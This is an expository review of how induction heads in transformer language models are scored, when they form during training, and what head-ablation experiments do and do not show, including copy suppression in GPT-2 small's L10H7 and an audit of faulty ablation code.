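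The test's 25 tokens contain no repeated block, so an induction head has nothing to match, and the score reflects what the head writes from whichever tokens it happens to attend to. Olsson and colleagues also left out the start token by mistake and noted that some heads got anomalously low scores as a result. Aoyama and colleagues, who use a version of the score called "logit attribution", point out that it counts only the direct path from the head to the logits, so it misses anything later layers do with the head's output.

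The direct path may explain one odd result. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attends to the matching word when a text repeats a sentence in another language. It scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, while a head in the same model that copies literally scores 0.75 and 0.89. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers need to process the first head's output further. Even so, its copying score of 0.20 is far above chance, since it means that the attended token receives between 40% and 60% of the total rise, depending on how the formula is read.

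In small attention-only models, the logit-based score correlates well with eigenvalue positivity. This suggests that the calculations are correct, but not that the direct path is the important one, since both measures are computed along that path.

### How closely matching and copying go together

Olsson and colleagues found that heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, and that the relationship was stronger among the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. They showed this in plots and gave no correlation coefficient. For their larger models, the plots emphasise 100 heads, chosen partly for their high prefix-matching scores. The largest model has 1,600 heads, so its plot does not reliably show how the two scores relate across the whole model.

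Aoyama and colleagues also found a high correlation in the models they trained, so they report only prefix matching in the main part of their paper. That is reasonable for finding out when a model's best induction head appears. It would be riskier for a study that selects individual heads, because a strong correlation leaves room for exceptions. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and left them as an open question.

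### L10H7, a head that attends and suppresses

The best-studied exception is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Researchers first noticed it in sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and Mary handed some milk to", which the model should complete with "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* describes name mover heads, which attend to "John" and copy it. The paper classes L10H7 as a *negative* name mover because it also attends to the name but lowers its logit.

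McDougall and colleagues found that this is an instance of a more general behavior they call copy suppression. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", which is already in the text. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

The weights show the same thing. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended fully to each token in the vocabulary in turn. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000. With so many strongly negative entries on the diagonal, eigenvalue positivity should also be negative. Results on real text support the calculation. In a large collection of web pages, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases.

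L10H7 attends to earlier occurrences of the token that the model is about to predict, whereas an induction head attends to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token. To test this, McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the best match was the token itself.

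They then removed everything the head does except suppressing tokens that the model already predicts strongly, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The change was 23.1% as large as when they replaced the head's whole direct contribution with its average, so copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only the head's attention in this way preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what L10H7 writes. The analysis does not predict exactly when the head will suppress a token, or by how much.

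On repeated random tokens, L10H7 lowers the logit of the correct next token more than any other head in GPT-2 small. Copy suppression may explain this. By layer 10, the induction heads have already raised the logit of B after A B … A. L10H7 detects that prediction, attends to B in the first copy and pushes the logit back down. The prefix-matching score counts attention to that same B, so L10H7 scores high even though it works against induction. It may not match the prefix at all, because it can rely on the earlier heads' prediction.

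L10H7 still reduces the model's average loss on ordinary text, mostly through its direct effect on the logits. Its effect on the model's confidence is less clear. McDougall and colleagues' plot shows L10H7 reducing overconfidence, but they write that removing its direct effect makes an overconfident model underconfident. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should instead make the model more overconfident.

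A head's label can hide this kind of overlap. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, recalculated induction scores for GPT-2 small and labelled the top ten heads as induction heads, unless the earlier work on names had already labelled them. L10H7 was already labelled a negative name mover, so it would keep that label however high its induction score was.

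McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in several GPT-2-style and Pythia models. Heads that suppress names in these models also tend to suppress the correct token on repeated random tokens, though the effect is weaker in Pythia. In GPT-2 Medium, their test of the attention rule identified two of the three heads that most strongly suppress the correct name.

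## Scores for a whole model and for its training

Prefix-matching and copying scores describe single heads, and even GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Researchers need one number per model to compare models or to follow one model through training. They either combine the heads' scores or measure the model's loss without looking at the heads.

### From many heads to one number

The usual ways of combining head scores are to take the maximum, to take the mean, or to count the heads above a threshold. Here are invented prefix-matching scores for two models with eight heads each:

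| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Head scores | one at 0.90, seven at 0.02 | four at 0.40, four at 0.02 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Heads above 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Heads above 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

X has the higher maximum score, but Y has the higher mean. Y has more heads above a threshold of 0.3, while X has more above 0.5. A model with a score of 0.25 in every head would have a higher mean than X or Y, but no heads above either threshold.

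The mean also depends on heads that have nothing to do with induction. If X had eight more heads scoring 0.02, its mean would fall from 0.13 to 0.075, even though the score of its one strong head stayed the same. This makes means hard to compare between models of different sizes. A count, by contrast, can be higher for a larger model just because it has more heads that could pass.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* reports the maximum score across heads because, it argues, one specialised head is enough to carry out the mechanism. Aoyama and colleagues also follow the best head. The maximum is suited to showing whether a model has any induction heads, but it doesn't show how many heads contribute. It is also the summary most affected by chance. If a head without learned structure has a 1% chance of exceeding some value, the best of 16 such heads has a 15% chance and the best of 144 has a 76% chance,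 assuming the heads are independent.

One specialised head is enough only if the rest of the circuit exists. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, models receive a series of random vectors, the last of which resembles an earlier one, and have to output the vector that followed that earlier one. The single-layer models failed at this task, even though their best head scores rose during training.

### Two scores based on loss

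The in-context learning score is a model's loss at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

If the average loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra context. Olsson and colleagues, who defined the score, reverse the sign in part of their paper and call this 0.4 nats of in-context learning. A nat is the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the probability of the actual token is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson and colleagues chose these positions somewhat arbitrarily. Token 500 is near the end of their 512-token test texts, and by token 50 the language and type of a text are usually clear.

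The score defined this way counts any use a model makes of context, not only induction. By token 500 the model has also had more evidence about the topic, the style and the people in the text. The score depends just as much on how well the model predicts with little context. Olsson and colleagues noticed that removing most of the heads that are not induction heads seemed to increase in-context learning. They explain that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context, so damage to the general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute. Suppose the damage raises the loss from 3.0 to 3.5 at token 50 and from 2.6 to 2.9 at token 500. The model is now worse at both positions, but its score has improved from −0.4 to −0.6.

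The score is also a poor way to rank trained models. Olsson and colleagues found roughly the same 0.4 nats in models ranging from two layers to 13 billion parameters. The large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage over the small ones within the first ten tokens, before the positions the score compares. Choosing other positions gave similar results.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) subtracts the mean loss over about the first 50 tokens instead of the loss at token 50. The mean includes the start of the text, where prediction is hardest. If the mean is 4.0, the model in the example scores −1.4 instead of −0.4. Results from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable, although they share a name.

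The induction gain uses repeated random tokens in place of ordinary text:

induction gain = mean loss on the first block − mean loss on its copy

A higher gain is better. If the tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model's expected loss on the first block can be below ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A model that copies perfectly has almost no loss on the copy, apart from its first token, so its gain is close to 10.8 or higher.

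The gain is a more specific measure than the in-context learning score because random tokens have no topic or style that could help a model predict them. But a model can achieve a large gain without any induction. For example, it could track only which tokens have occurred and, after a block of 50, spread its probability evenly over those 50. Its loss on the copy would be ln 50, or 3.9 nats, and its gain would be 6.9 nats. That is 64% of the gain from perfect copying, even though the model uses no information about the order of the tokens. A model may also start with a loss well above 10.8 because its predictions suit ordinary text, and part of its gain may come from adjusting to random text.

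Accuracy separates these cases better. Aoyama and colleagues measure associative recall, the share of tokens in the copy that the model ranks first. The model that ignores order would get only about 2% right. But accuracy misses partial progress. If the correct token climbs from rank 50,257 to rank 2, the loss falls but accuracy doesn't change. Aoyama and colleagues also report the correct token's mean rank, which reflects such a climb. In their example training run, accuracy rose slightly later than the best prefix-matching score.

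### The phase change

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and then stayed there. (Elsewhere, they put the change at 1 to 3 billion tokens for their small models.) In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose steeply. The loss curve also has a visible bump there, the only place where improvement sped up instead of slowing down. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. One-layer models had no such bump, never formed induction heads, and developed little in-context learning.

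Changes in individual predictions also pointed to induction. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at completing "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". This mistake is stronger evidence of induction than the improvement, since few mechanisms would produce it, while many could help with a repeated name.

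The two abrupt changes line up in so many models that they are probably connected. Olsson and colleagues also saw the same pattern in small models trained only on books. They found no scheduled change in the training settings that would explain the timing. In the small models, though, the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, inside the window of 1 to 3 billion.

However, a shared cause would produce the same curves. Olsson and colleagues suggest that, at this point in training, a model may be learning to use the output of one layer in another, which would make induction heads possible along with any other mechanism that needs several heads. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 snapshots each, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling. For these models,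 we know little more than that the two changes fell between the same few snapshots.

The constant score after the window is hard to interpret too. The loss at token 50 keeps falling as training continues, so the 0.4-nat gain has to come from tokens that are harder to predict, which may require new mechanisms. For this reason, Olsson and colleagues consider their argument stronger for the phase change than for the end of training.

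### What the architectural change adds

To go beyond observation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j−1)

The model learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. In the sequence A B … A, a head with s near 0 has a key at B that describes A, so it can match the second A and attend to B without a previous-token head. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, the jump should now appear in a one-layer model and appear earlier in a two-layer model, and both happened.

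This result partly answers the objection about a shared cause. A one-layer model has no earlier heads to draw on, so a general ability to combine layers cannot explain its jump. But the change gives heads access to the preceding token, which they could use for purposes other than induction, such as responding to particular two-word phrases. The result shows that this access is enough to cause the jump in a small model, but not how much of an ordinary model's in-context learning comes from induction heads.

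Olsson and colleagues are cautious about large models, and rate their evidence for them as "medium" overall. They trained smeared-key models with only one and two layers, and ablated heads only in small models. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning, which allows for other mechanisms as well. The alternative they take most seriously is that larger models have the capacity for many other kinds of cooperation between heads. If these also form during the phase change, they could together contribute more than the induction heads above some model size.

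### The order in which the parts appear

A single abrupt window says little about how the circuit comes together. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked at this more closely in a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. They didn't use head scores to divide the training into stages. Instead, they estimated the local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change the weights slightly without affecting the loss, and they drew a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off. Only then did they check what else had changed in each stage:

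| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs |
| 900–6,500 | The model learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more to the preceding token |
| 8,500–17,000 | That attention rises further, two second-layer heads gain high prefix-matching scores, and the in-context learning score improves |
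| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

This order fits the two-head circuit, in which the induction head depends on the previous-token head. According to their composition scores, the heads' weights had begun to line up between steps 900 and 6,500, before their attention or the model's output changed measurably. A sudden rise in the prefix-matching score therefore marks when the circuit starts to work, but the circuit can begin to form much earlier.

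Hoogland and colleagues' written definition scores attention to the earlier A rather than to B. If they computed the score that way, the timing is less certain. They found the first four stages again in five runs with different starting weights and data orders, but they present their results as a case study and do not claim that other models develop in the same way.

They also trained a transformer on a task without text. Each sequence paired random vectors with numbers using a hidden linear rule that changed between sequences, and the transformer had to predict the number for a new vector. A version of the in-context learning score again improved during one early stage of training. The vectors almost never repeat, so a head that relies on exact earlier copies could not help with this task. An improvement in the in-context learning score therefore does not prove that a model is doing literal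 induction.

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, the two kinds of head form almost together. All the heads of a two-layer model had negligible scores after 120 training steps, but by step 200 both kinds had formed and the loss had dropped. Models with up to 32 layers behaved similarly, and harder versions of the task made the transition later and more gradual. The task may explain the contrast with the language model. Attention to the preceding token is useful by itself in ordinary text, where it helps with common phrases, but in the artificial task it brings no benefit until an induction head can use it.

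### Predicting when induction heads form

The window that Olsson and colleagues found belongs to their own training set-up. Aoyama and colleagues tried to predict the timing from settings that a researcher knows before training starts. For each model, they plotted the best prefix-matching score over time and fitted three connected straight lines to the curve, for the initial plateau, the rise and the final plateau. The first bend is the emergence point. They used 35 models, with 50 million to about 7 billion parameters, and arrived at a formula with two predictors:

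number of updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the batch size, the number of texts the model processes before each update of its weights, and C is the context size, the length of those texts in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size lowers the updates to about 2,170 but raises the tokens to 71 million. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. Model size had no significant effect once the formula included batch size and context size.

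The correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens overstates the fit, because the number of tokens is the number of updates times B times C, so B and C enter both sides of the comparison. A harder test was to fit the formula to 28 of the models and predict the other seven. Most values of R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, were then between 0.8 and 0.9, which is still good for a formula with only two predictors.

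The formula may not transfer to very different set-ups. The small models of Olsson and colleagues processed about a million tokens per update in contexts of 8,192 tokens. The formula predicts emergence at about 0.4 billion tokens for these models, well before the 1 to 3 billion at which the change took place. Their contexts were longer than any used to derive the formula, and their learning rate took much longer to reach its full value.

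Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial sequences, varying how often a token A returned after an earlier A B (the frequency) and how often B then followed again (the reliability). Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although both settings contain the same number of repeated pairs. Copying the earlier B is a good strategy if it is usually right, even when A rarely returns.

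The choice of score affected some of these conclusions. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated sequences from a process in which the next token did not depend on the current one, and then added repetition. The prefix-matching score showed no induction heads, even with heavy repetition, but other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour in some of the same models.

Early emergence also doesn't indicate a better model. With contexts of 1,024 tokens and a fixed amount of training text, larger batches made induction heads form after fewer updates. The final loss on new text improved up to a batch size of 64 and then got worse.

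### Changing the training data

Chen and colleagues changed which texts a model learned from. They first estimated how much each training sample contributed to a head's score. Retraining a model once for every sample would take far too much compute, so they used influence functions, which use the gradients of the loss and the score to approximate the effect of giving a sample more weight. They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the period in which induction heads form. In some runs they left out the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, and in others they duplicated them.

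Leaving the influential samples out of training delayed or weakened the rise in prefix-matching scores, and duplicating them accelerated it. Doing the same with random samples made little difference. The influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, database records and repeated meaningless strings. This agrees with Aoyama and colleagues' findings on repeated pairs.

No small set of texts was indispensable, though. The scores eventually reached similar levels whether Chen and colleagues removed or duplicated the influential samples. In one experiment they ignored 95% of the samples in a stretch of training, and the score still rose. In another test, synthetic repetitive text raised the score at the end of the training interval from 0.43 to 0.49 in the smallest model and from 0.51 to 0.56 in the largest. A gap of that size between two models at an intermediate checkpoint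 could be lasting or temporary. In the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, duplicating influential samples lowered the score at first, so an early checkpoint would have suggested that the extra data was harmful.

The in-context learning score changed along with the prefix-matching score. In-context learning suffered when Chen and colleagues held back induction heads and improved when they promoted them. They call this direct causal evidence for the link that Olsson and colleagues proposed. It is stronger evidence than co-occurrence because the researchers chose which data each model received. But they manipulated the heads only through the data, and repetitive text might teach a model several ways of using its context. A comparison with random samples does not rule this out, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible. Separating the contribution of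 induction heads from everything else that repetitive text teaches requires intervening on the heads themselves.

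## What ablation shows about heads with high induction scores

A prefix-matching score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model's performance depends on that head. Researchers test this by ablating the head, which means removing or freezing its output, and measuring how much worse the model does at a task. Ablating the highest-scoring heads usually does more harm than ablating other heads, but the size of the difference depends on the task, the kind of ablation and the choice of comparison heads. Many of the heads that matter most for a task don't score especially high.

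### Zeros, averages and blocked attention

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Suppose a head writes 9 along some direction for half of all inputs and 7 for the other half. Replacing these values with 0 removes the difference between the two kinds of input, but it also gives later components a value far from any they received in training. Mean ablation replaces them with their average, 8, and so removes only the difference.

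The average depends on which texts it is computed from. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, averaged each head's output over 500 long samples of ordinary English. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over prompts from their tasks, so an ablated head's output still reflects whatever those prompts have in common, such as their layout.

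Blocked attention, or attention knockout, keeps the head but stops it from attending to certain positions by setting their attention logits to minus infinity. The softmax then redistributes their weight among the remaining positions. In the "A B C A" example, a head that can't attend to B gives a third of its attention to each of the other three positions and raises the output logits of A and C. Blocking can therefore harm the prediction more than removing the head, which wouldn't raise either logit.

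Olsson and colleagues also used a version of ablation that removes a head's output but freezes the attention patterns of all the other heads. The logits then depend almost linearly on the heads' outputs, which makes contributions easier to measure. But this method misses the contribution of previous-token heads, which help induction by changing where later heads attend.

Papers do not name ablation methods consistently. Bajaj and colleagues use "mean ablation" for making a head attend equally to all positions, so the head still writes an average of the values at those positions.

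### Why comparison heads should come from the same layers

Removing any head may do some harm, so researchers also remove an equal number of random heads for comparison. But high-scoring heads often cluster in certain layers, and the harm may depend mostly on the layer. Suppose that removing ten typical heads from the middle layers lowers accuracy by 6 points, while removing ten random heads from the whole model lowers it by 2. Removing ten high-scoring heads from the middle layers could also lower accuracy by 6 points, which would make them look three times as important as random heads even though they are ordinary for their layers.

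Crosbie and Shutova avoid this by matching layers. If three of the high-scoring heads are in layer 24, their control removes three random heads from layer 24. They also average over three random draws, since a single draw could include an important head by chance.

### Recognising patterns from examples

In 2024, Crosbie and Shutova tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on sequences with made-up labels. In the repetition task, "Foo" marks sequences that repeat two letters, such as X H X H, and "Bar" marks random ones. The model sees some labelled examples and has to label a new sequence. The researchers applied mean ablation to the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, which is about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads. With ten examples, Llama's accuracy in percent was:

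| Task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Word pairs (fruit and animal) | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so about ten heads accounted for most of what the model gained from the examples of repetition. Removing ten heads did not much reduce accuracy on the word pairs, but removing 31 did. InternLM2-20B's accuracy on repetition fell less, from 88.1% to 73.4% without the top 1% of heads and to 72.5% without the top 3%.

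To check whether removing heads caused general damage, Crosbie and Shutova compared accuracy with ten examples and with none on standard language tasks. When Llama had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut the benefit of the examples, measured as the difference between the two accuracies, by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On nearly all tasks, accuracy with examples fell more than accuracy without them, which suggests that these heads matter for using examples in particular. However, the benefit can also shrink because accuracy without examples rises. This partly explains why, on one task, removing a random 3% of InternLM2's heads reduced the benefit more than removing the 3% with the highest scores.

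A more specific test stopped the high-scoring heads from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. At the colon before the answer, for example, they could not attend to the labels after earlier colons. Blocking this attention in 1% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy on repetition to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% after removing them. In InternLM2, blocking it in 3% of heads lowered accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% after removing them. The heads' importance therefore depends on where they attend. But this doesn't prove that they use induction, because a head that finds the labels in some other way would lose the same information.

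Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, rebuilt these tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and scored the two labels separately. On repetition with ten examples, removing the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy on patterned sequences by 77 percentage points but raised it on random sequences by 15 points. Part of the drop was therefore a shift towards answering "Bar", and average accuracy over both labels fell by only 31 points.

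Doan and colleagues write that removing three heads is enough to cause a collapse of this size. However, nearly all the drops they quote match their results for removing 3% of heads (31 heads), and their conclusion describes only modest drops at 1% (ten heads), so 31 is the safer figure. They also describe the target of their prefix-matching score in two ways, first as the token that comes next and then as the earlier occurrence of the current token. If they used the second, their ranking favours duplicate-token heads.

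Doan and colleagues also removed 250 "repetition neurons", which are MLP neurons in the last layers that become more active once a text starts repeating itself. Removing these together with the heads lowered the share of correctly labelled patterns by more than 90 percentage points on three of the five tasks, while removing random neurons and heads had almost no effect. They propose a cascade in which induction heads detect the pattern and then activate the neurons. But in a strict cascade, removing the neurons would have no further effect once the heads were removed. The extra damage suggests that the neurons also receive information about the pattern by other routes.

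### Recalling lists and transcribing speech

Repeating a list in order is closer to what the prefix-matching score measures. In April 2026, Bajaj and colleagues gave models prompts with ten lists of 14 letters. A copy followed each list except the last, which the model had to copy itself. The table shows how likely the models were to continue from one letter to the right next one:

| Model | Intact | Top 50 heads removed | 50 random heads removed | Top 100 removed | 100 random removed |
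|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads clearly does more harm than removing 50 random ones. When 100 are removed, most of that difference disappears, and in the instruction-tuned Qwen removing random heads does more harm. Removing that many heads may break the model regardless of which ones are chosen. The random heads were drawn from outside the 300 highest scorers but were not matched to the high scorers by layer, so some of the difference at 50 heads could be due to depth.

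In another experiment, Bajaj and colleagues gave the models 500 words in random order, repeated one of them, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it the first time. In the base version of Gemma-2-9B, removing the top 100 heads lowered this probability from 0.071 to 0.002, but removing 100 random heads lowered it to 0.005, so the first result is not strong evidence for induction heads. In most of the other models, removing random heads made the right word more likely, perhaps because some of those heads normally work against copying. The base Llama gave the right word a probability of only 0.001 before ablation, so ablation could not lower it much.

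The best-controlled evidence comes from speech recognition. Fedorchenko and Alumäe studied systems in which a small trained network converts speech into vectors that a frozen language model can read. The model then writes the transcript, much as if it were copying a text. They took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on ordinary text tokens and blocked their attention to the speech. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of ten heads from the same layers. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. The ranges cover three training runs:

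| Language model | Intact | Top ten heads blocked | Random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

A score computed on random text tokens thus picked out heads that matter for speech, and the control rules out a general effect of those layers. But the score missed most of the important heads. When Fedorchenko and Alumäe ranked heads by how much blocking each one raised the loss, 33% to 40% of the top 3% were also in the top 3% for prefix matching, compared with 4% to 9% for random heads from the same layers.

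Multiplying the high-scoring heads' output by 1.5, the opposite of ablation, lowered Llama's average error rate in noisy recordings from 41.9% to 39.9%, while amplifying random heads raised it to 42.4%. Amplifying the high-scoring heads helped Ministral slightly and did not help Gemma.

### Heads chosen by their effect on few-shot tasks

Yin and Steinhardt asked whether function vector (FV) heads explain few-shot learning better than induction heads do. FV heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". To find them, they gave a model ten examples with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts with correct answers. The head's FV score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. Unlike the prefix-matching score, it measures a causal effect.

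In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by FV score and the top 2% by induction score had no head in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. The two scores are still related, since FV heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for FV. Removing more than the top few percent of heads by one score therefore also removes many of the top heads by the other.

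In Yin and Steinhardt's first test, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, as Crosbie and Shutova had found, but less than removing function vector (FV) heads did. They then repeated the test but kept any induction head whose FV score was in the top 2%. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads did about as much harm as removing random ones. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious harm. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

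The result reversed for the in-context learning score, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, this score depended more on induction heads than on FV heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. So which heads matter for in-context learning depends on whether the term means learning a task from examples or predicting later tokens better than earlier ones.

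The comparison favours FV heads in one respect, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks and then tested them on different few-shot tasks of a similar kind. The test also leaves the shared heads in place. It shows that large models can do without the other induction heads on these tasks, but the shared heads may still help through induction.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 and FV heads around step 16,000, out of 143,000 steps. Many FV heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when the induction heads appeared, so these heads may have mattered more early in training than ablation of the finished model suggests.

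### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small

All these results assume that the code removes the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing implementation that did not. In GPT-2 small, an attention layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, 64 entries each, and multiplies the resulting 768 entries by an output matrix. Zeroing the first 64 entries before this multiplication removes the first head. The faulty code zeroed entries after the multiplication, when the matrix had already mixed the heads' outputs, so it removed a slice of every head's contribution.

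Huang compared the two versions on a small induction task, in which the model sees four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and has to predict the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The mistake is easy to overlook because the faulty version also changes the model's output and produces a plausible-looking ranking.

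In the corrected version, heads 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0 ranked highest. Three of these are in the first layer, where the induction circuit can't exist, and the list omits 5.5 and 6.9, two of the model's best-known heads with high induction scores. Huang used zero ablation and did not repeat the test with mean ablation. Zero ablation may exaggerate the importance of early heads if later layers rely on a constant part of their output.

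The five heads nonetheless had a real effect. Huang chose them on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an effect. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because the probability of the right word could fall a lot without causing more mistakes. The intact model got 99.5% of the examples right, even though it typically gave the right word a probability of only about 0.44.

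Huang then tested the same heads on simple addition, a task unrelated to copying. The effect on copying was only 0.139 nats larger than the effect on addition, so about two thirds of the harm was general. Random heads produced a difference at least that large in 7.8% of draws, and in 27.4% of draws in a larger repeat of the experiment. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the chosen heads did have a clearly larger effect on copying.

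### How redundancy hides a working head

In the worked example of the induction circuit, one head raised the probability of B from one third to 0.97. A second, identical head would raise it to 0.999. Removing either head would lower the probability by only 0.03, so a researcher who tested them one at a time might dismiss both, but removing both would lower it by 0.67. Olsson and colleagues ran into this problem in their early experiments and warned that a model's in-context learning is not a sum of contributions from separate heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) found that the five heads in GPT-2 small that behave most clearly as induction heads account for 60.8% of the induction gain, so other heads must contribute too.

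Later components can also offset the loss. Suppose induction heads add 6 to B's logit and a copy-suppression head takes away a third of whatever they add, leaving 4. If half of the induction heads' contribution is removed, they add 3 and the suppression head takes away 1, leaving 2. The logit falls by 2 instead of 3, so ablation understates what the removed heads did. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports this kind of change in Pythia-410M, where removing ten retrieval heads one after another brought copy suppression close to zero, while the contribution of backup heads grew.

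A backup head can have little effect until the main heads are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines one such head in GPT-2 small on the task of predicting who receives an object. The head adds 0.07 to the correct name's advantage in the intact model and 0.21 after the main heads are removed, but it already gives the correct name 0.29 of its attention in the intact model. Attention alone distinguished both main and backup heads from other heads well in this task, so an attention score can reveal a head here that ordinary ablation would miss.

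Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, 2026) dispute the idea that such components switch on when something breaks. They varied the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. On true-or-false questions, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, most of the later components they tested responded in proportion to the change. Many already opposed the signal, so weakening the signal also weakened their opposition. A single deletion can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it gives only two measurements, one before and one after.

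Ahmad and colleagues' analysis also shows that setting a component's output to zero can push its signal far outside the range the model normally encounters. They measure interventions on a scale where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite kind of input. In the earlier example, a head wrote 9 for one kind of input and 7 for the other. Replacing either output with 8 gives 0 on this scale, while replacing it with zero gives −8 for the first kind of input and +8 for the second. Ahmad and colleagues tested individual neurons and directions on one task, not induction heads, but the arithmetic applies to any component whose output has a large constant part.

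Redundancy can also depend on training. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short sequences of repeated random tokens to the training text of models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers. But removing the highest-scoring heads reduced few-shot performance less than in models trained only on natural text. In the smallest models, performance fell by 4.9% with the added sequences and 22.6% without them. Sabry and Belz suggest that the extra training created several heads that can replace one another. The models might instead rely less on those heads for these tasks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require removing the supposed replacements as well.

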